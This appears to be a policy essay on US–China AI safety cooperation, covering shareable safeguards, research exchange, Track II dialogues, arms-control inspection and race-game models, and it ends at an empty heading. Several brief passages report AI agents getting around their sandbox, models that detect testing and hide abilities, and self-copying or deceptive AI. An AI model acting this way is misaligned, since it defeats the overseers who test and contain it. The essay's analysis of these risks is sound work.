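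Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, looked for such subjects in 44 government and company documents from the two countries for *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. They collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the order on AI safety that supplied much of the American material, so current US policy may overlap less with the Chinese documents.

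Americans could learn something from these meetings too. RAND suggests that China's experience with incident reporting could help American officials design their own rules.

### Which AI safeguards resemble a lock

A nuclear lock was comparatively easy to share because it adds nothing to the force of the explosion and an engineer can describe it without describing the warhead. The basic idea was safe to pass on, but the lock is not completely separate from the weapon. The most advanced American type reportedly includes a control for the size of the explosion, and the details of installation were sensitive enough to worry the Clinton administration.

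The closest equivalents in AI are safeguards around a model that don't change the model itself. A laboratory might require two employees to approve any copying of the model's weights, keep the weights on a few guarded machines, or cut agents off from the internet during testing. It could explain these measures to a Chinese laboratory without revealing how it trained the model, and none of them would make a Chinese model more capable. As with the locks, the details would be more sensitive than the principle, since a plan of the guarded machines would help someone steal the weights.

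RAND is even more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation. It prefers to discuss subjects such as risk management procedures, incident reporting, and "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour that should cause alarm in any model. These discussions are less likely to leak technical secrets, but RAND concedes that some of them could encourage China to use AI more boldly.

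Training a model to behave well is much less like a lock, because it changes the model itself and the same methods can make the model more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar dual-use problem. In both cases, a laboratory may be unable to share the safety benefit without also sharing something that helps its competitor.

Unlike a warhead, an AI agent may look for a way around even a good lock, as OpenAI's agents did with their sandbox before the Hugging Face attack. A more capable model might defeat a method that held the previous one, so specialists would have to keep exchanging what they learned. Washington also had a working device to offer in 1971, whereas no AI developer has yet shown that it can reliably confine its most capable agents. For now, the most useful information American and Chinese laboratories could share may be how their methods have failed.

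If Washington offered China finished safety software, China would probably fear a kill switch, as Pakistan did, since Alibaba has already banned Claude over an alleged backdoor. American laboratories could avoid much of this suspicion by publishing a method and letting Chinese engineers write and inspect their own version.

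## Sharing research on testing and securing advanced models

American and Chinese researchers already publish much of their work on AI safety, and some of them write papers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. The paper's figures leave out 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show whether rivalry has reduced joint work recently.

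Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share without giving away too much. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the paper reflects a largely Western view of what is risky. It defines cooperation to include both coordination, where countries pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model together. Two rivals can coordinate without giving each other access to their models or computers.

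### How safety research can help a rival

Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including at tasks neither government wants it to do well. Even if both countries gain, the one that is behind may gain more. Bucknall and colleagues also see dangers in working together. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's computer networks, researchers would need to know those networks in detail, and few governments would describe them to a rival. A dishonest partner could also plant a backdoor in shared software or use shared computers for something harmful.

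One of RAND's examples of a safety method with other uses is training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that earn better ratings. The method works equally well whether the raters reward support for freedom and equality or support for Communist Party ideology. Bucknall and colleagues add that the method can improve a model's performance along with its safety.

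Tests of hacking ability have a more direct second use, which is training models to hack. Testers might build a practice network, give the model a target inside it, and write a program that checks whether the model got in. A developer could train a model on the same network by letting it try thousands of times and rewarding each success. A more realistic test would also be better training material.

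RAND's other example is interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Researchers hope it will provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, though, their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies limited by American export controls.

The case for secrecy is weakest for training from human feedback, because developers in both countries already know the basic method. It is strong for a good hacking test, which a rival could use immediately. Interpretability is the hardest to judge, because nobody can tell in advance which findings will lead to a cheaper model. A government that wanted to avoid any risk would have to withhold all interpretability research, including the many findings that would only have helped Chinese engineers notice a fault.

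### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues apply these concerns to four research areas. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification research develops ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a training run used. It is unlikely to improve anyone's models, because it usually confirms something the owner already knows. A country is also more likely to trust a verification method that its own engineers helped to develop. However, a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it cheat undetected. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws could reduce this risk.

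Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they carry little risk of leaking secrets. For example, the two countries could adopt a common definition of an AI incident, which would make their domestic records comparable and help the staff of the planned incident channel. Governments and companies sometimes use technical standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors who have used trade rules to impose their preferred standards on foreign companies in China, but consider such misuse the exception.

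Infrastructure means the tools and computers that researchers use, from Inspect, the British institute's software for running tests, to a jointly owned computing cluster. Sharing software like Inspect reveals little about anyone's models. Sharing a cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to train a harmful system. One counterargument is that a rival would find it hard to make rapid progress on a shared cluster without the other side noticing. That is true, but a government that wanted to hide such work would do it on its own computers.

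The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Scientists can compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing anything about national security, but comparing tests for hacking or weapons-related knowledge could expose sensitive information. To find the most a model can do, testers also need techniques for drawing out its best performance. One example is the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved models' results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their products. If Washington shared a new technique of this kind to make Chinese testing more accurate, the technique could also improve Chinese models.

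Treasury Secretary Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which could involve protocols or evaluations. Officials would be sharing protocols if they explained when a company should test a model and who must approve its release, and evaluations if they handed over the hacking tasks used in the tests.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the areas by risk and do not estimate the benefits. Protocols may be easy for rivals to share partly because they contain little that is new, while a sensitive test might prevent a disaster that a shared definition would not. Bucknall and colleagues accept this possibility and do not advise governments to avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

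### From risk frameworks to the security of weights

The level of detail shared can matter as much as the subject. The table below combines the concerns of Bucknall and colleagues with RAND's and ranks five subjects roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Subject | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk frameworks | Public guides, such as those from NIST in the United States and an industry alliance in China | Danger thresholds based on classified tests |
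| Test procedures | Ways to check that a model has not already seen the questions in training | Techniques that draw out a model's best hacking |
| Test results | A finding that a model has a dangerous ability | A full record of how the model carried out an attack |
| Safeguards | Ways to confine an agent during tests | Training methods that also make the model more capable |
| Security of weights | A common standard for protecting them | The layout and known flaws of a laboratory's defences |

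Besides the risk frameworks at the top of the table, RAND suggests that American and Chinese officials compare lessons from running a safety institute and "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain ability. They could discuss the form of such a promise without revealing whether any model had come close to triggering it.

Test results may be most useful to a rival when they concern its own model. If CAISI sent Z.ai the details of its biological tests on GLM-5.2, the company could improve its next model before releasing it. This would reveal something about American testing methods but nothing about American models. Sharing the results of American tests on an American model would reveal more and give Chinese engineers less to fix.

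Governments have conflicting interests in the security of model weights. The United States would like Chinese laboratories to protect their weights from criminals, but American intelligence agencies may want access to them, and China presumably has the same conflict over American laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues suggest following the example of encryption, where countries agree on international standards and keep their own implementations secret. They also propose research into how outsiders could confirm that a laboratory has taken proper precautions without seeing the weights. These measures are less useful to Chinese companies that publish their weights.

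Safeguards that still work after a model is published would be more valuable to those companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model. A model that has never seen instructions for making a pathogen is harder to adapt to give weapons advice than one that has only learned to refuse. Bengio and colleagues also want better ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and tests of whether someone could train that knowledge back in. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise consider the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. They warn that China would see any pressure to stop publishing its models as an attempt to hold it back.

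Even for a data filter, the details can be sensitive. A broad description, such as "remove papers on making viruses more contagious", reveals little, but a complete list of the removed papers would give someone trying to make a weapon a reading list.

### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) is more open than RAND to sharing technical methods. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that strong binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its security. The two countries would still exchange information about emerging threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities. Unofficial meetings could cover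 less sensitive subjects. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this is mostly coordination.

Sheehan accepts that some methods will make Chinese models more capable. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a direct technical exchange seemed too risky, the specialists could discuss general approaches to testing.

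RAND is more worried about the 2%. It partly agrees with the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, so secrecy only delays them. But it answers that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. If the American lead is four to nine months, a method that brought Chinese progress forward by one month would cut that lead by between a ninth and a quarter.

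If Chinese researchers would soon find a method on their own, the United States loses little by sharing it, but sharing also makes Chinese models safer for only a short time. If they would need years, both the loss and the benefit are larger. The length of the delay therefore doesn't settle whether to share it. How much the method improves safety relative to capability matters more, but nobody has a common scale for the two. Sheehan's percentages are only illustrative. A laboratory might be able to show that a method reduces harmful answers by a quarter on one test, but it would struggle to show that the method makes the model a quarter less likely to escape its operators' control.

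Sheehan's example also leaves out how much people use the model. Suppose an AI agent causes one serious accident in every 10,000 uses, and a country uses it a million times a year, resulting in about 100 accidents. A method that cuts the risk of each use by 25% would reduce this to 75. But a safer agent is more attractive, and if the method led people to use it a third more often, accidents would return to 100. The method lowers the total only if it increases use by less than a third.

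The calculation should count only the extra use that the method causes. Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year. If use of the agent were going to grow fivefold anyway, there would be 500 accidents without the method and 375 with it. The total would rise sharply, but the method would still have prevented 125 accidents. It would increase accidents only if it raised use by more than another third, from five million to above about 6.7 million.

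The new uses may also be more dangerous than existing ones, as RAND fears they would be in military systems. If each new use were twice as risky as an existing one, an increase in use of only a sixth would cancel the benefit. Sheehan's example is therefore most persuasive for methods that protect systems already in wide use, such as chatbots and coding agents.

Sheehan also favors talking because each side would learn how seriously the other takes a risk. Like the political scientist Sarah Kreps, he expects leaders without information to assume the worst. American officials could not simply take China's word that it was testing for a danger, but by asking questions they could often tell whether their counterparts had thought hard about it. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, which he distinguishes from trust in its intentions. He concedes that officials who understand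 a risk may still fail to act on it. A country might also send its best engineers to the talks while its companies ignored their advice.

Both countries would contribute to the exchange. Sheehan points out that China has regulated AI in detail for four years and requires models to be registered and tested. He does not want the United States to copy rules that restrict speech, but thinks it could learn from how Chinese officials and companies carry out the tests. Future safety breakthroughs may also come from China. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for access to American chips, because he doubts that a government making a half-hearted concession would do the work properly.

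### Where the two countries' documents agree

Parallel work is easier if the two countries worry about the same things. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which included laws, technical standards, company policies and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then separately rated the countries' overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not measure how consistently its members sorted the passages, so the ratings depend heavily on their judgement.

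Reliability and transparency were the only risks with strong overlap between the two countries. The countries also largely agreed that AI can itself improve safety, for example by finding flaws in software, and that governments should consult industry and outside experts. The overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and model testing, and weak on privacy, risk assessment and information disclosure. RAND recommends risk management as a safe subject for discussion, so the two sides do not already agree on every subject that reveals few secrets.

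The two countries sometimes used similar words for tests with different aims. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked institute, tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but it treated such help as forbidden content, in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked how much an AI system would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. A model that refused every question about chemicals would pass a test for forbidden content, but it could still be dangerous if it had the knowledge and someone removed the refusals.

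The two sides also had different reasons for using outside auditors. American companies promised independent tests partly because outsiders may find problems the developer missed. An Alibaba policy paper presented outside testers as an option for companies that could not do the testing themselves.

The American half of the comparison is dated, because 161 of its 189 passages came from nine executive branch documents, and the most important of these, Biden's order, has since been revoked. Chinese practice may have moved closer to American practice. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories knew about tests for dangerous abilities but did not yet use them regularly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a later finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations had become more like American and British ones.

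Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. This seems to conflict with the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which rates evaluations as a difficult area and also has Saad Siddiqui as a lead author. The two papers are compatible if the governments agree on which dangers to test for, and roughly where the danger begins, but each keep their tests private.

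### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials have discussed these questions for years in "Track II" dialogues, where participants do not formally represent their governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, describes the main ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began theirs in October 2019 and have held 12 rounds. Funding from private foundations helped it survive two changes of American president. Its most concrete product is modest, a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, last updated in January 2026. Something similar could help officials who mean different things by "incident" or "control".

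Leading computer scientists have met five times since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and helping to develop weapons. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

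China Focus argues that this kind of cooperation intensified while official relations worsened. Its evidence is mainly meetings and joint documents, which show that the contacts continued but not that any laboratory changed its methods as a result. The essay acknowledges that the research seldom reaches policymakers. For example, nobody is responsible for passing the glossary's definitions to NIST. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreigners unsure whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal view.

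The Singapore Consensus is the broadest current statement of what researchers in both countries want to study. The first version, in 2025, drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development website. The 2026 version, which followed a conference in May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group.

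Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may hide what they are able to do or behave better than usual. This problem affects laboratories everywhere, and Bengio and colleagues make it one of their research priorities. They want tests that still work on such models, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues think that countries could often agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. This is too optimistic for some of their own priorities. They call for harder tests of AI's offensive hacking ability, which is the kind of research that RAND would hesitate to share. American and Chinese scientists can agree that the world needs these tests and still have good reasons to build them separately.

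They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked strong enough reasons to use them. If so, new research will improve safety less than domestic rules or incentives will, and exchanges between the two countries will help most when a laboratory wants to take precautions but does not know how.

### Legal limits on exchange

American law restricts what researchers may share and with whom. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual checks. An academic may have to find out whether a foreign colleague has military links, check sanctions lists for the colleague's institution, and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods and technologies. Companies must report certain foreign investments to a government committee that reviews them for national security risks. Their main complaint is that few of these checks take account of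 the particular technology. A check based on names could block a harmless paper on biased answers because its author works for a sanctioned company, yet allow someone to send a powerful hacking test to an unlisted university.

A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily such rules can go wrong. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important in AI research, announced that it could not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions because the California-based foundation behind it had to obey US law. The rule would have excluded companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, responded with a boycott. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS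 Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March and apologised, Baptista reported for Reuters. The organisers had linked to a broader set of American restrictions than the one they had to follow, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. They returned to their earlier practice, which still excludes organisations on a narrower sanctions list. The law had not changed that week, but the organisers' mistake about its reach provoked a boycott that could have cut many Chinese scientists off from the conference.

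Access to the models is more unequal. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the order for Fable 5, but in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander reported that only approved American users could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese research institute's request for access to Mythos, and had included no Chinese organisation in Project Glasswing, through which about 150 organisations in 15 countries use the model to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander see some defensive value in Chinese access but consider it politically impossible in Washington. American testers can download the leading Chinese models and examine them freely, but Chinese scientists have no comparable way to check American claims about the safety of Mythos.

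The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in 2024 to compare tests and share research, also did not include China among its founding members. Meetings in third countries avoid some of these obstacles. A Huawei employee, for example, contributed to the Singapore Consensus four months after the mistaken NeurIPS rule, which would have shut the company out.

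## Why states seldom accept inspection

American and Chinese researchers can exchange methods without letting anyone into their laboratories, but a monitoring agreement might require them to admit the other country's inspectors. Rival states have usually refused such inspections, even when both sides would have been better off with fewer weapons.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

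Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer of them. A government could prove it was honoring such an agreement by opening every base and factory to foreign inspectors, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse because inspectors who can look everywhere also learn how to defeat their host. The paper therefore finds it incomplete to explain the lack of agreements, as is common, by each side's fear that the other will secretly cheat.

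In one model of arms control, a state might arm in secret, and its rival can offer concessions in return for restraint, build more weapons of its own, or attack. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but reveal so little else that the rival would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. No deal is possible if the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating is higher than the highest chance the host can safely allow. For example, if inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would also expose the host's air defences, no inspection scheme would satisfy both governments.

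An arms agreement needs more inspection when a state could arm quickly and gain a great deal from it. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban, because one hidden weapon changes the balance much less. States will accept less inspection when other secrets lie close to what the inspectors have to see. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow to produce it, and they contain little else of military interest. But a government could turn that material into bombs at any of dozens of bases, and inspectors would have to search them all.

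In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. However strong the temptation to cheat, the host could grant more access until inspectors were certain to catch any cheating. This assumes that inspectors with enough access can see everything, which is more plausible for missile factories than for software.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could enlarge an army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked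 limits on those forces. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France or Germany to find out. A country would have a similar reason to refuse inspection if its AI were weaker than its rival believed.

Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s because inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's safety. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that both guarded his life and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

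Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is too confident, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone and might have invaded anyway. The case is more persuasive as a warning against treating a refusal as proof of guilt. If China or the United States kept the other's inspectors out of a data centre, the excluded country could not safely conclude that the site hid a forbidden project.

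### Missiles and biological weapons

The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the best-known successes of monitoring. After failing to agree on a freeze in 1964, the two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missiles, in 1972. They could do so because each could by then count the other's launch silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that the two countries also worked together on monitoring techniques, including satellite methods and on-site inspection.

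Satellites could not reliably count the smaller missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because their mobile launchers could move at night. Early in the talks, Washington proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet government thought the inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and industrial processes.

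American negotiators then devised a narrower check, according to Coe and Vaynman. Inspectors would have access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the system could miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country. The two sides went on to destroy almost 2,700 missiles.

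The Soviet Union changed its mind for political as well as technical reasons. Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If so, a good inspection method may go unused for years until a government is willing to adopt it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from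 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Disease research is difficult to inspect because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the amounts needed are small. An inspector can recognise a banned missile by its size and shape, but may need to know why scientists are growing an organism to tell whether their work is banned. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off severe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that visits would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence programme, and would still fail to catch cheats.

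On their theory, though, governments should not have made the Biological Weapons Convention, since neither side could detect violations well enough. Washington probably signed because it did not think it was giving up much. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. A government may sign an unverifiable treaty if it has little wish to do what the treaty bans, but the treaty will not restrain a rival that wants to. Few people in Washington or Beijing think they could easily do without advanced AI.

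Inspections also did not guarantee that the missile treaties would last. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

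### Why AI resembles germs more than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares the main weapon technologies of the past 150 years to see how civilian uses affect arms control. It considers whether outsiders can tell a military version of a technology from a civilian one, and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and armed forces. If outsiders cannot tell the versions apart, inspectors need to look closely, but if the technology is also used throughout the economy and armed forces, a close look reveals many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

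The chapter on AGI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues places AI in this zone. Software that routes delivery drones can also direct a swarm on a battlefield, and an army may need only hours to adapt it. The chapter therefore rejects proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world. Governments accept those visits because a civilian nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, ships or aircraft. The chapter argues that inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose both military systems and commercial secrets.

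The argument is most convincing for a ban on military uses of AI, because an inspector would have to know what each system was for. It is weaker for a limit on the size of training runs. If the technical means exist, inspectors might measure how much computing a data centre does without reading the model, much as the INF sensor identified a missile without revealing its design. Most large data centres belong to companies, and Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be easier to open to inspection than military ones. However, these data centres may also hold valuable model weights or be used by intelligence agencies.

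Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies whose military systems would carry hidden digital marks, run on special hardware or explain their decisions in a way people can follow. They cite Cold War rockets as a precedent. Intercontinental missiles and space launchers looked alike, but the superpowers later put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so outsiders could distinguish them.

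Governments buried their missiles to protect them, so the difference this created served their own military interests. A government has no such reason to keep a digital mark on a secret weapon, and could remove it. The cartel's proposed audits of military AI would also give foreigners access to some of a country's most sensitive systems, which is the problem the marks were meant to solve. Even perfect marks would not help with a civilian model that escaped its developer's control.

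The two scholars accept that the cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and cheating brought only a limited gain. They also assume that reaching AGI first would not let a country eliminate its rivals. Many people who worry about a race assume the opposite, and if they are right, the plan would fail when governments most needed it.

### Models of the race

Even if inspections revealed no unrelated secrets, governments might prefer to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models this as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In this game, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries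 end up sabotaging each other.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These shared risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to work together to stop the technology from spreading.

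Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows how large the shared risk must be. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by spending less on safety. The first to get AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious country facing a faster rival has a smaller chance, *x*, of being first. If either country speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

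A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is larger than *c*, both countries speed up, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, neither country benefits from speeding up while the other stays cautious. For example, if the winner receives 10, the loser receives 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating a faster rival, the gain from speeding up alone is 0.25 × 8, or 2. Mutual caution is then stable if each country's expected loss from catastrophe is greater than 2. The countries could also reduce the temptation to speed up by sharing the benefits of AGI, which would bring *A* and *B* closer together.

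Repeated decisions encourage cooperation less than usual in this model because the arrival of AGI ends the game. Abraham and colleagues suppose that countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, earning some return from ordinary AI progress along the way. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period, these returns matter most, and caution can last if it yields higher returns than speeding up. The prize for being first matters more if AGI could arrive at any moment. Governments that expect AGI within two years will therefore be harder to hold to an agreement than those that expect it in twenty, unless they also fear it more.

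The last stage before AGI may be unstable even with good inspections. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification can calm the early race, when neither side is close. But a country that learns from inspections that its rival has almost finished might rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

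### A worked example

A simpler game shows what shared risk and monitoring each contribute. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If both countries restrain their AI development, each receives 3. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. If both race, each receives 1. If either or both race, each country also loses *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

| | China restrains | China races |
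|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States −*c*, China 4 − *c* |
| **United States races** | United States 4 − *c*, China −*c* | 1 − *c* each |

If *c* is zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is 1 better off if it races, whether the other races or holds back. If *c* is at least 1, a lone racer receives no more than 3, so neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint.

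Monitoring can keep restraint stable even when governments fear catastrophe less. Suppose monitoring has a probability *q* of catching a country that races. If it does, the other country races too, and the first country's payoff falls from 4 to 1, before subtracting the loss from catastrophe, *c*. Its average payoff from racing is therefore 4 − 3*q* − *c*. Restraint is stable if this is no more than 3, so 3*q* + *c* must be at least 1. If *c* is 0.4, a 20% chance of detection is enough. Even if neither government fears a catastrophe at all, a one-in-three chance is enough.

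Mutual racing nevertheless remains stable at every value of *c*. A country that stops while its rival continues receives −*c* instead of 1 − *c*, because it still faces the danger but gives up its share of the benefits. Without monitoring, restraint is therefore the better choice only for a government that thinks the probability that its rival will also restrain itself is at least 1/*c*. If *c* is 2, the government must think this at least 50% likely, and if *c* is 1, it must be certain.

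With monitoring, a government can be less confident that its rival will show restraint, because a country that catches its rival cheating early can start racing before it falls behind. If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time and *c* is 2, a government needs to be only about 17% confident in its rival's restraint. Inspection therefore deters a government that wants to cheat and reassures one that would cheat only out of fear.

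In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is this kind of "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, racing towards it risks war between the great powers, loss of control and damage to democracy. In terms of the example, they think *c* is already high enough for mutual restraint to be stable. But a government will act on its own estimate of *c*, which may be much lower.

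The example also shows how much intrusion a government might tolerate. Each country gets 3 from mutual restraint and 1 − *c* from a race, so restraint is worth 2 + *c* more. If inspections expose secrets worth more than that, a government would rather race openly than accept them. A greater fear of catastrophe therefore reduces the monitoring the countries need and increases the amount they can tolerate.

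### How the answer changes during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a similar test to study a pause in frontier AI development. Cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan adds that this condition can fail over time, because countries keep installing chips during the pause. A country that cheats later will have more computing power and catch up sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

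In Gan's main scenario, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch a paused leader, but less than six months after a two-year pause. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. If both sides did verified safety research, the agreement would last between 25 and 26 months instead of 19. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the dates. The monitoring cost also covers only resources, and including the cost of exposed secrets would shorten the agreement.

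A limit on new chips would slow AGI development, but it would also require more inspections. Gan finds that a country six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as many chips as the leader, and that the leader would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it.

### What the models leave out

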